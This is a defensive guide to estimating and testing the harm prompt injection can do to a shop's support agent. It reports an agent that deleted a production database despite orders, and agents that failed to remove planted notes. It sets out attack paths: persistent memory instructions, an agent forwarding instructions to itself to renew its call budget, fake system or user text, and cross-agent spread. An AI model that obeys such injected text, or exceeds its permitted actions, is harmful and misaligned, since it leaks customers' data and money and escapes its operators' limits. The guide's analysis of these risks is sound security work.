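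Suppose the shop's developer runs the parcel-tracking server on the owner's laptop. The server's description mentions only tracking numbers, but its process could open the owner's tax records and saved keys. Unless a sandbox limits the server, the reviewer should assume it can reach everything the laptop account can open.

### The lethal trifecta

A list of separate rights can also hide a dangerous combination. Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and outside communication form the "lethal trifecta", which lets an attacker steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the last two broadly. Exposure to untrusted content includes any way an attacker's text or images can reach the model, and outside communication includes any route that could carry the data out.

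Someone who approves tools one at a time can miss the risk they create together. The shop's agent has a mailbox reader, a customer search and an email sender, each with an obvious use. Willison partly blames MCP for this problem because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. But a single tool can create the same risk. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issue reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

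Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route by which data could leak. A team that assembles its own set of tools has no vendor to do this, so he advises avoiding the combination altogether. The shop would have to give up its support agent to follow that advice literally.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, sets out a broader rule and opens with the example of an email assistant. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes the rule, which says that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injections reliably. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* adds that an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

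| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing state |
| Scope | The agent's combined tools | One session |
| Advice | Avoid the combination | Two properties at most, or supervision |

"Changing state" means altering anything that lasts, such as a record or a file, and its inclusion in the Rule of Two is the most important difference between that rule and the lethal trifecta. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails, opens their records and cancels orders, while staff write every reply and the shop sends no automatic notices. The agent can't send data out, so it doesn't have the lethal trifecta, but it has all three of Meta's properties and fails the Rule of Two if it runs without supervision. The Rule of Two is the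 better test here, because a stranger's email could still make the agent cancel other customers' orders.

Conversely, if a person approves every outgoing email from the shop's agent, the agent complies with Meta's rule but still has Willison's three capabilities. How much the approval step protects the shop depends on whether the person reads the emails or just clicks "approve".

Counting properties by session can make an agent look safer than it is. The shop could have one session read emails and save notes, and another read the notes, search the customer table and send replies. The second session appears to have only two properties because it never opens an email, but the notes still count as untrustworthy input.

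The diagram accompanying the rule, as Conffab describes it, labels any two properties together "Safe". The rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, so the label goes too far. Even without access to customer records or other sensitive systems, the shop's agent could send fraudulent emails in the shop's name. An agent with no untrusted input can also do serious damage by mistake. Neelou and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a production database despite an explicit order not to make changes.

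### The AI Risk Quadrant

The assessment by Neelou and colleagues, for the second quarter of 2026, shows how common the trifecta has become. It covers 100 agents in ten classes and scores each one in its default configuration. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* sets out three scores:

- Attack surface, from 1 to 10, measures how easily someone can compromise the agent. It combines ten weighted factors, with tool execution and external data counting most, and rises when researchers have published attacks on that particular agent.
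- Blast radius, from 1 to 10, measures the damage a compromised agent could do. It covers code execution, network access, files, credentials, actions without approval and the ability to deploy software.
- Defence controls, from 0 to 15, cover input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring, with up to 3 points for each.

The quadrant plots the agents' attack surface against their defences. Only 11% of the agents had a large attack surface and strong defences, while 40% had a large attack surface and weak defences.

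There is also a combined score, and a buyer could easily misread it. With $A$ for attack surface, $B$ for blast radius and $D$ for defences, it is

$$\frac{B\,(A D/7 + 5)}{A + 5}.$$

A higher score is meant to be better, yet the score rises with the damage an agent could do. If $A$ is 5, an agent with no defences and a blast radius of 9 scores 4.5, which Adversa AI rates as medium risk. An agent with adequate defences ($D = 7$) and a blast radius of only 2 scores 2, which counts as critical. This is deliberate. The formula is designed to give higher scores to capable agents with matching defences and lower scores to agents that do little. The three separate scores are more useful to a shop that wants the least dangerous agent.

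Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in 98% of the agents, but their definition of its third part varies. It is "outbound action" in one place and the ability to execute tools in another, while the scoring method requires a channel for sending data out. They also attribute some conversational agents' lower scores to a missing part of the trifecta, although by their own count every conversational agent has all three parts. The combination is probably very common, but the 98% figure isn't precise enough to show that 98 agents could leak data.

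The assessment also reports that 83% of the credits it gave for defences had no public evidence behind them. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, Neelou explains that independent verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. An unverified defence may therefore work well, but the buyer should ask the vendor for evidence.

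The project describes itself as independent and vendor-neutral. Adversa AI hosts it, and all three named authors list the company among their affiliations. Other contributors come from organisations including Cisco, CrowdStrike, OWASP and NIST, the US standards agency. As a security company, Adversa AI has a commercial interest in making agents look risky, but it has published the scoring rules, so readers can check how it reached a score.

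Adversa AI offers the scores for comparing and ranking agents, but says comparisons are meaningful only between agents in the same class and quadrant. Even there, the trifecta alone gives a buyer almost no help in choosing between two agents. If 98 of 100 agents have it, only $98 \times 2 = 196$ of the 4,950 possible pairs contain one agent with it and one without, so the test can't distinguish the agents in the other 96% of pairs. It can still show that an agent needs a closer look.

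The same is true of two versions of the shop's agent. The current version can read any customer's record and email it to anyone. A more limited version could read only the verified sender's orders and reply only to the address on file. Both have the trifecta, because they read untrusted text, have access to private data and send email out of the company. But a stranger who took over the current version could get other customers' addresses, while a customer who took over the limited one would receive their own order history.

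## Estimating the harm one crafted message can do

Two agents with the lethal trifecta can differ greatly in the damage they could do, so a review has to estimate that damage for each agent. The reviewer assumes that one crafted message has worked, then traces what the agent could do until something outside the model stops it.

### Three measures of reach and harm

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security chiefs defines three measures:

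- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after enforced controls have done their work.
- The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can bring about by itself, before a person or a separate rule has to decide whether it may go on.

The guide's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person must approve every message, the agent can no longer email a customer's details on its own. But it has already read the records by the time the person sees the draft, and refusing the draft doesn't undo that. The records are in the context window, probably in the harness's logs, and on the model provider's servers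 if another company runs the model. They could also leave by a route that needs no approval, such as a link posted in a team chat that fetches previews. The approval step lowers the maximum completed effect, but the effective blast radius still includes the read and every other route by which the records could leave.

Only enforced controls reduce the harm one crafted message can do, so a sentence in the agent's instructions does not lower the estimate. OpenAI distinguishes a policy that blocks payments above a threshold from an advisory check, such as a second model that recommends asking a person. It warns against relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must never happen automatically.

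Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI describes the effective blast radius as the "plausible" harm that remains. "Possible" is the better word for a review, because a reviewer who considers only plausible harm may leave out a path on the grounds that the model would probably refuse, even though the chance of refusal is a separate question.

### Assuming the message works

If a message works with probability $p$ and does harm $H$ when it works, the expected harm is $pH$. This section estimates only $H$. Testing provides evidence about $p$, which can change whenever the shop switches models or an attacker finds better wording. $H$ depends on the tools, limits, credentials and data, so a reviewer can calculate it from the configuration without sending any attacks.

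Multiplying likelihood by harm too early also hides the size of the possible loss. If a message has a 2% chance of costing the shop €8,000, the expected loss is €160, but the shop would lose either €8,000 or nothing. The owner needs to know whether the shop could survive losing €8,000.

Some researchers use the same assumption to test the software around a model. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) wrote the compromised model's output himself, a tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. He passed it to LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, and LangChain's normal code carried it out against a simulated payment system.

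He also read the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex (another such toolkit) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. By default, none checks whether a particular amount or destination is allowed. They restrict which tools or actions are available, and may check that an amount is a number, but both €200 and €20,000 would pass that check. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may have others that he couldn't see.

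A reviewer should therefore count a limit only after finding the code that enforces it and testing it with unusual values as well as large ones. Mellafe Zuvic's own control program once accepted "not a number" as an amount because this special value passed the check against the maximum.

### The procedure

1. Choose a source and an attacker who can write to it, using the source and sink matrix.
2. Assume the agent does whatever the attacker's text asks.
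3. List every call the agent could then make, with the largest values each tool accepts.
4. Follow the results. If a call changes a record, sends a message or saves a note, find out which other system, agent or later run will read it.
5. Stop each path at the first check that doesn't depend on a model reading the attacker's text.
6. Write down what the agent has disclosed, changed, spent or stored by that point, how much of it, whether anyone can reverse it, and who would notice.

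At step 5, a check ends a path only for the calls it refuses. The shop's card check allows refunds to the card that paid, so the reviewer has to keep following the path for those refunds.

To investigate an incident, Li and colleagues start from a suspicious event, trace it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then judge whether it broke a rule. An estimate needs only the forward trace, because nothing has happened yet. Their audit questions include whether a risk persists and whether it spreads to other agents. Both are easy to miss because hostile text can enter an agent's memory without doing harm at the time, which is why step 6 includes what the agent has stored.

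The estimate should include how visible the harm is, because that affects how long it continues. Staff would see a false message in the team chat within minutes, but a false note in the agent's memory could affect its work for months.

### The shop's figures

For the shop, the source is the public mailbox, and the attacker could be anyone with an email address. We assume that code limits the agent to 40 calls per run, 50 records per search and €200 per refund, and that refunds go only to the card used to pay.

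If all 40 calls are refunds, €8,000 leaves the shop:

$$40 \times €200 = €8{,}000.$$

This requires 40 payments large enough to refund and an email containing the order details the refund tool needs. If the agent has to look up the orders first, one search can return 50 customers. That search takes the place of one refund, leaving 39 refunds worth €7,800 in total.

If the attacker wants customer data, one call has to be the email that sends it out. The other 39 can be searches:

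$$39 \times 50 = 1{,}950 \text{ records}.$$

This estimate assumes that no search returns a customer the agent has already found and that one email can carry all the records. The model's output limit might rule out such a large email, because the model would have to write out every record in it. But that limit wouldn't protect the shop much. If each email could hold only 500 records, the agent could still make 36 searches and send out 1,800 records in four emails.

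One run can't reach both totals, because each uses all 40 calls. A run with one outgoing email and $r$ refunds can cost the shop €$200r$ and leak at most $50(39-r)$ records. With 20 refunds, that is €4,000 and 950 records. Losing both €8,000 and 1,950 records would take 80 calls.

The other tools can do harm too:

| Effect | Most in one run | Can the shop reverse it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
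| Refunds the shop doesn't owe | €8,000 | Only if customers pay the money back | The owner, when checking payments |
| Customer records sent to a stranger | 1,950 | No | Possibly nobody |
| Fraudulent emails in the shop's name | 40, or more if an email can have several recipients | No, only by sending a correction | The recipients, if they are suspicious |
| False posts in the team chat | 40 | Yes, with a correction, unless staff have acted on them | Staff |
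| False notes in memory | 40 | Yes, once someone finds them | Possibly nobody until a later run uses one |

The maximum completed effect is the worst row in this table, as judged by the owner. For most shops that is probably the leak, because nobody can recall the leaked records, while customers can return refunded money. A shop with €5,000 in the bank might decide the refunds are worse.

These figures measure the shop's loss, not the attacker's gain. An attacker who has placed one €200 order gets back €200 and keeps the goods, while the other €7,800 goes to uninvolved customers. To receive the full €8,000, the attacker would first have to spend that much in the shop. A thief may therefore have little reason to trigger all 40 refunds, but someone who wants to hurt the shop has one. An owner who considered only the thief's profit would estimate the loss at €200 when it could reach €8,000.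 Similarly, an attacker might earn very little from a list of customer data that causes the shop months of trouble.

The same figures also limit the harm the agent can do by mistake, with no attacker present.

### When one message affects later runs

The limit of 40 calls applies to each run, but one message can affect several runs. Suppose the attacker's email makes the agent save an instruction to send out another batch of customer records whenever it handles an email. At 1,950 records a run, six runs would send out 11,700 customers' records and the seventh would send the rest of the table.

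The note itself uses some calls, so the reviewer should check whether seven runs are still enough. In the first run, the agent saves the note and sends one email, which leaves 38 searches. In each later run, it opens the note, updates it to record how far it has got, and sends one email, which leaves 37. The total after seven runs is

$$50 \times (38 + 6 \times 37) = 13{,}000,$$

which is still more than 12,000. Six runs would reach only 11,150.

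An attacker could get the same result without using memory, because the agent can email any address, including the shop's own support address, and every incoming email starts a run. A crafted message could make the agent forward the instructions to itself and get 40 new calls each time. With one email to the attacker, one to the shop and 38 searches per run, seven runs would again cover the whole table, without waiting for another customer to write. Unless the harness ignores mail from the shop's own address, the cap on calls per run doesn't limit the harm one message can do.

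#### How often a planted note works

The seven-run figure assumes that every later run obeys the note. Experiments on agents with memory give different answers about how likely that is.

In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in two places: a memory file that the harness loads at the start of every session, and a list of scheduled tasks. They then ran five more sessions, each with a fresh agent. The share of attempts that successfully planted a scheduled task ranged from 3.3% with GPT-5.4 to 93.3% with Qwen3. The rate of harm from planted instructions did not steadily decline over the five sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, 22.2% of attempts planted instructions in the memory file, and between 16.7% and 22.2% of all attempts led to harm in each later session.

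Part of this stability comes from the experiment's design. In every later session, the agent received the same memory or task list and much the same prompt, so Xu and colleagues describe each round as effectively identical input. The results therefore show that a planted instruction doesn't lose its effect on its own, but they don't show what happens as the agent does other work and its memory fills up.

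In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to one tool result, let the agent continue with other tasks, and counted how many later tasks included the action the attacker wanted. Across five memory systems, the share ranged from 7.8% to 21.0% with ordinary attack text and from 9.3% to 46.3% with text refined for each system. When tasks came from several kinds of work and memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the share was 0% to 5.3%. The 0% was for Letta, which had the highest share in the refined test.

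Much of the difference probably comes from how each system retrieves notes. A harness that loads the whole memory file gives the model the hostile note every time, while a system that searches its memory may not find the note among hundreds of others. The reviewer can check which method the shop's agent uses.

Even a low rate may not protect the shop. If the first run works and the agent follows the note in 5.3% of later runs, the attacker would get the six further successful runs needed after about $6/0.053 \approx 113$ emails on average. A shop that gets 30 emails a day would receive that many in less than four days. The leak could also fade, because Yang and colleagues found that the effect weakened over later sessions in four of the five systems.

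Deleting the original email doesn't solve the problem. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that false memories can influence an agent's later use of tools after the hostile text is gone. The shop also shouldn't rely on the agent to clean up. When Xu and colleagues told agents they could inspect and edit their stored notes and tasks, the agents didn't correct or delete a single planted entry. The harm continues until a person finds the note, so the estimate should state how many times the agent could run before anyone looks.

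### When the message reaches other agents

Suppose the shop adds a bookkeeping agent that reads the team chat and can pay suppliers. The support agent can post in the chat, so a stranger's email can now reach the bookkeeping agent through it, even though the stranger can't write to the bookkeeping agent directly and the support agent can't pay anyone. The harm estimate for the public mailbox therefore has to include any supplier payments the bookkeeping agent can make before the first independent check.

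*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a message from one agent to another as an action, just like a tool call. It treats any action beyond the minimum that the user's request needs as a privilege escalation. A post that leads the bookkeeping agent to pay a false invoice would count as an escalation as soon as the support agent sends it.

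Agents can also influence each other without sending messages. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a poisoned note in one agent's private memory can enter a shared memory and influence an agent that never saw the original attack. It points out that looking only at the messages between agents would miss this, so the reviewer also needs a list of every store that two agents share.

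There is less evidence about how often attacks spread this way. In the six-agent test system described in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks that cascaded from one agent to others succeeded 28% of the time and had the highest impact per success. That rate applies to one system, and one successful hop doesn't show that an attack will keep spreading. To test for continued spread, *Mind Viruses* (2026) exposes fresh agents to a newly infected one and repeats the process for each generation. An agent counts as infected only if its files contain both the idea and instructions likely to make the agent pass it on. A reviewer can stop at one hop if the next agent has no way to pass text on, but not just because the attack seems unlikely to spread further.

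### A formal limit on delegated harm

Some agents start helper agents and give them part of a task. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) sets out rules under which a helper can never reach more than the agent that started it. The rules apply to a chain $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$, where $p_0$ is a person, $p_1$ is the agent working for that person, and each later member receives its authority from the one before.

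Each member has a scope, $S(p_i)$. It lists the resources, types of action and classes of data that $p_i$ may use, along with combinations of actions it may not perform. $R(S(p_i))$ is the list of resources alone. The operator gives each resource $r$ a score between 0 and 1, $\text{blast}(r)$, for the damage that misuse could cause. The maximal blast radius is then

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) \cap \{\, r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i) \,\}.$$

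Here $\beta_{\max}(p_i)$ is the maximum total damage score allowed for $p_i$, and $\beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i)$ is the amount the chain has already used. The formula therefore gives every resource that $p_i$ may use without exceeding the remaining damage score. Software outside the model sets a budget of six ceilings at the start of a session. One limits damage, and the others cover the length of the chain, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across different domains, and computing cost.

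The theorem is

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) \subseteq BR_{\max}(p_{i-1}),$$

which means that a helper can't reach a resource its parent couldn't. The proof uses three rules:

- A helper's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and what the helper's role allows, so it gains no resources.
- A helper's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's.
- Whatever the parent has already used counts against the helper too.

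Under the last two rules, the helper's remaining budget is no larger than its parent's, so any action that fits the helper's budget would also have fit the parent's.

Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.72 for a customer record and 0.78 for sending an external email. A parent with a ceiling of 1 that has used nothing could use either resource but not both, because their scores add up to 1.50. The set $BR_{\max}$ still contains both, because each fits under the ceiling on its own. Likewise, the shop's €8,000 and 1,950 records are both possible, but not in the same run. By default, Muruaga multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each step, so a helper's ceiling is 0.7, which is too low for either resource.

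#### Where the theorem stops

Under the theorem, a helper can have exactly the same reach as its parent. Multiplying by 0.7 lowers the ceiling, but this shrinks the set of reachable resources only if one of them scores above the new ceiling. If the parent's ceiling is 3, the helper's is 2.1. No resource scores above 1, so the helper can still reach everything in its scope.

It also doesn't cover several helpers working in parallel. Suppose the shop's agent could start two helpers, each with the same tools and 40 calls of its own. Neither could do more than the parent, but together they could issue €16,000 in refunds. To prevent this, the software would have to count both helpers' calls on one shared counter.

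The software has to enforce the limits on a child agent's access. If a toolkit gives the child its parent's token, the child has all the access that token grants unless something outside the model restricts it. *When Child Inherits* (2026) examines how one successful injection spreads among parent and child agents, and proposes a registry that fixes which resources each role may use.

The theorem doesn't cover the shop's bookkeeping agent, because the support agent didn't start it or give it any authority. The bookkeeping agent has its own, wider rights and reads what the support agent posts. This is the confused deputy problem again, and narrowing the rights of helpers doesn't prevent it.

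Muruaga's limits also don't account for the saved note, because they apply within each session and he assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions. In his tests, the system allowed an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another. If each of the shop's runs counts as a session, an attacker whose note steers seven runs can use the full budget seven times.

Finally, the rules don't check whether a permitted action is a good one. In a public set of test attacks, they blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the attacks in which a single action did the harm. A refund the shop doesn't owe is that kind of action. Muruaga treats checking individual values as a separate problem that other tools have to solve.

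### Counts and scores

The shop's estimate is in euros and records. Many risk assessments instead use ordinal scores, such as low, moderate and high, which rank items but don't measure how far apart they are. The AI Risk Quadrant also scores blast radius, from 1 to 10.

Counts have practical advantages over scores for a small team. Anyone can check that 39 searches of 50 records make 1,950, and a tester can run the searches on the staging copy with invented customers. An owner can compare €8,000 with the bank balance or an insurance policy, but has nothing to compare with a blast radius score of 7.

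Scores also depend on choices that are easy to overlook. Muruaga calculates his from three ratings, with default weights of 0.4 for scope (how many people or systems are affected), 0.4 for irreversibility and 0.2 for sensitivity. With these weights, an email scores 0.78 and a customer record 0.72. Swapping the weights for scope and sensitivity reverses the order, with the email at 0.74 and the customer record at 0.80. The definition of a resource matters too. If the whole customer table counts as one resource, the score doesn't show whether the agent read one record or 1,950.

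*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) proposes scoring an injection's effect by comparing how much an agent's privileges grow under a hostile prompt and under a harmless one. This could reveal an attack that gets the agent new credentials, but it could miss the shop's leak entirely, because the shop's token already covers all 12,000 customers and the agent needs no new privilege to send out their details.

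Still, counts treat all records as equal, which is a serious weakness. One delivery note that reveals where someone is hiding from a violent partner could matter more than 1,949 ordinary addresses. The owner also can't use arithmetic to work out how many euros a record is worth. Scores also help a company with hundreds of agents decide which to review first. The shop has only one agent, so it can keep a separate count for each kind of harm, note any unusually sensitive data beside it, and let the owner rank the rows.

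### Two objections

One objection to worst-case estimates is that they don't distinguish between agents. Nearly every useful agent reads some untrusted content and can send information somewhere, so a pessimistic reviewer could list "total compromise" as the worst case for all of them.

That happens when a reviewer describes the worst case in words and leaves out the limits. A hairdresser's agent might read the same kind of email as the shop's agent but only be able to book appointments, up to 40 a run. At worst, one run fills the diary with 40 false bookings, which staff can see and cancel. The estimate assumes that both agents follow strangers' instructions, but the harm they can do is very different.

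The objection is stronger for agents that can run any command on a computer with an open internet connection. Their worst case covers everything that computer can reach, so two such agents on similar machines may well get the same estimate. This shows that no enforced limit makes one agent's worst case smaller than the other's, but the reviewer will need other information to rank them. For example, one agent might read email from anyone while the other reads only files that three employees can edit. The reviewer records that difference when choosing the source and attacker in step 1, and can also test how often attacks succeed.

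The other objection is that nobody knows all the connections, so any total will be wrong. The team chat might feed a program that a former employee set up. A supplier's agent might pass on hostile text from a company the shop has never heard of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a compromise can enter from another organisation's agent along a path the deploying organisation can neither see nor control.

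If the review misses a connection, the true worst case can be larger than the estimate. The shop should therefore treat €8,000 and 1,950 records as the maximum harm through the paths in the review, but only as a minimum for the true worst case. The report can also mark where the reviewer could not trace a path further, for example with "team chat: other readers unknown".

This problem affects some figures less than others. The payment system enforces the €200 limit, so it applies to every refund the agent requests, whichever hidden source influenced the request. The reviewer doesn't have to find every supplier's agent to know that one run can't refund more than €8,000. The shop has no comparable limit on what happens to customer records after an email leaves, so the owner knows from the count of 1,950 how many people the leak affects, but not how widely their details might spread.

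## Testing whether the attack paths are real

The reviewer estimates harm by assuming that a crafted message works. A tester checks that assumption on the deployed system or on a copy with the same settings. The tester may find that a path on the reviewer's map fails in practice, perhaps because a mail filter removes the message or a tool rejects the call. They may also find a path missing from the map, such as an administrator page open to the internet.

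### Why the model comes last

SRLabs tests in a fixed order:

1. Exposure and configuration, such as debugging pages that outsiders can reach
2. Identity and privilege, meaning what the assistant's account can open
3. The surrounding application, including its service accounts and logs
4. The model and the agent loop, including injection, tool use and memory

The company assistant whose debugging mode had been left on failed at the second step, so SRLabs did not need to test the model. The operator hadn't asked for a review but fixed the flaw before SRLabs published it. SRLabs treats this as a single case and has not yet produced a study of how common such attack paths are.

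A good reason to test in this order is that the early steps take less time. An open administrator page normally responds the same way every time, so one request is enough to find it, while a model may reject a message 19 times and follow it on the 20th. SRLabs instead describes this as the order in which an attacker meets the parts of the system, which doesn't quite fit the shop, where a stranger with the support address reaches the model first. The shop's reviewer could finish the first three steps in a morning by trying the harness's administrator pages from outside and sending requests directly to the database and payment system with the test token.

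When the tests do reach the model, SRLabs follows each attack until it causes a real action or disclosure, because odd output alone isn't a vulnerability. If a hostile email makes the shop's agent reply in rhyme, the tester knows the email can steer the agent but doesn't have a finding yet.

### What one researcher found on live MCP servers

Testing the software around a model can uncover many flaws without attacking the model itself. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for flaws in MCP servers on the public internet. In July 2026 he gathered candidate addresses from 11 sources, including certificate records, software registries and internet scanners. He confirmed 640 live servers by starting a normal MCP session with each, then ran automated tests on 414 of them and checked the strongest results by hand.

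Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. One was in a document-search tool that put the user's query straight into a database command. When he added a harmless fragment of database code to a query, the response was far larger than normal.

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a common way of giving software limited access to an account. He sometimes calls these servers "unauthenticated", but some used fixed tokens or other keys. In the one scan where he counted servers that let anyone call a tool without credentials, he found 106 out of 464 (23%).

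The evidence also varies in strength. Padilla used one server's tool to request an internal address that can supply cloud credentials. The response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and he treated the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the address. But a connection timeout could also cause a delay. A tester could get clearer evidence of where the tool can send requests by asking it to fetch a page on the tester's own server and checking whether the request arrives.

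These results don't give a rate for all MCP servers. The 414 servers weren't a random sample, Padilla worked alone, and he hasn't measured how often his automated tests are wrong. Servers also appeared and disappeared quickly, and 193 of 464 were gone three days later. A server that disappears may return at another address with the same flaw, so a tester shouldn't record a missing server as fixed.

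### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes a test of Perplexity's browser assistant in April 2025, before its launch. The testers first divided the system into two trust zones: the user's machine, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools could fetch pages, control the browser and search the user's history, so they moved data between the zones.

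The testers used that map to choose a single goal for every attack. When a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, the attack should send the contents of the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. This made success easy to judge, because the testers could check the server for the emails instead of deciding whether the assistant's answer seemed suspicious.

They used four techniques, alone or together:

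- Presenting the attacker's steps as directions for summarising the page
- Inventing a security check that the assistant supposedly had to complete
- Making text look like instructions from the system
- Making text look like a request from the user

All five resulting exploits reached the goal. Several sent the assistant to an ordinary-looking address that redirected to Gmail, where the user was already logged in. In another, one page posed as the user and granted permissions that a second page relied on.

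One exploit contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and refused to act on it. A tester who tried only the corrected version would have recorded a failed attack, even though the misspelled version worked.

Trail of Bits didn't publish success rates, so the audit shows that these paths existed but not how reliable they were. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed the gaps before launch. The firm draws five recommendations from the work:

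1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different checks for each.
3. Test regularly with a library of injection techniques, including attacks that take several steps.
4. Give the agent only the permissions it needs, then check what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, clean and monitor the text the agent reads, as with any other untrusted input.

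The success of the fake system and user messages shows how hard the second is to achieve inside the model.

### Using a graph to choose tests

A reviewer can list the shop's paths by hand, but a coding agent may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, use a graph to find paths worth testing:

1. Software reads the agent's code and settings and draws its components, with links for calls, data and control.
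2. It marks possible weaknesses and existing safeguards on the graph.
3. It searches for paths from places an outsider can influence to dangerous operations, such as running a system command.
4. For each path, a language model writes a test message and a conversation that brings the agent to the right point.
5. The software runs the conversation and checks what the agent did, and experts review the findings.

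This process produced 70 paths and 44 confirmed vulnerabilities across five open-source coding agents, and 12 of the vulnerabilities now have public CVE identifiers. It took about 40 minutes per agent. If each vulnerability came from a separate path, 26 plausible paths failed when tested.

Lv and colleagues also compared their tool with two others on Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Their tool found 11 vulnerabilities. *Agent Audit*, which analyses code without running the agent, found none, and AgentFuzz, which tests with single prompts, found three. Testing with single prompts can miss attacks that work only after earlier turns have put the agent in the right state.

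AGENTLENS found 15 of 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, and raised no false alarms. But it missed five, so a clean result from such a tool can't show that an agent is safe. AGENTLENS also needs the agent's source code, which the shop wouldn't have if it rented its agent. Lv and colleagues tested it mainly on coding agents.

Even a confirmed path may depend on help from the tester. In one attack on Aider, a coding assistant, a hostile project file contained an internal network address. The tester, playing the user, asked Aider to fetch that address, and Aider normally requires the user to confirm such a request. The test showed that Aider didn't check where the address led, but not that the file could have triggered the request by itself. A report should therefore record which steps the attacker took and which the tester took as the user.

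### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which a crafted message achieves the attacker's goal. It means little unless you also know how many attempts were made, whether the attacker could learn from failures, and which defences were on.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models, mostly from 2025. Participants could see the agent's response and revise their attack. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

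Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. A buyer comparing two reports therefore needs to check which attempts each one counted.

Test results for newer models vary widely depending on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models score below 1% against attacks carried over from that competition, citing Google's own safety report for the figure.

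They then built a stronger attacker at Google DeepMind. Sixteen AI agents, in eight teams, wrote attacks, saw the results and shared notes, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which at least one attempt worked:

| Target model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
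| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These percentages are shares of scenarios, not of attempts. If every attempt against Gemini 4 Argon had the same chance of success, a chance of about 0.13% would be enough to break 34% of scenarios within 320 attempts. A supplier could describe that same result as "99.9% resistant" per attempt or as a third of scenarios broken.

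The attacker's ability mattered too. Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker in this table. When three weaker Gemini models attacked instead, none broke any Argon scenario within 150 attempts.

The results don't apply directly to the shop. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the Gemini models and made the attacker's goals harmless, such as logging a health measurement during a tutoring task. A model might follow that kind of instruction but refuse to send customer records to a stranger. In a smaller test with Google's defences on and malicious goals, another attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, given up to 25 attempts.

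### Why fixed test sets mislead

Many developers test a defence against a saved collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this reveals little about an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it. They attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, using four approaches:

- calculating which changes to the text would help
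- training a model to write attacks by rewarding successes
- generating many variants and improving the best ones
- recruiting more than 500 people to attack by hand

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, two defences that used prompts to keep the model on the user's task let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, but an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

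Nasr and colleagues think fixed tests fail because developers often design defences against the same kinds of attack that the tests later use. They also warn that the AI models used to judge results can make mistakes, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

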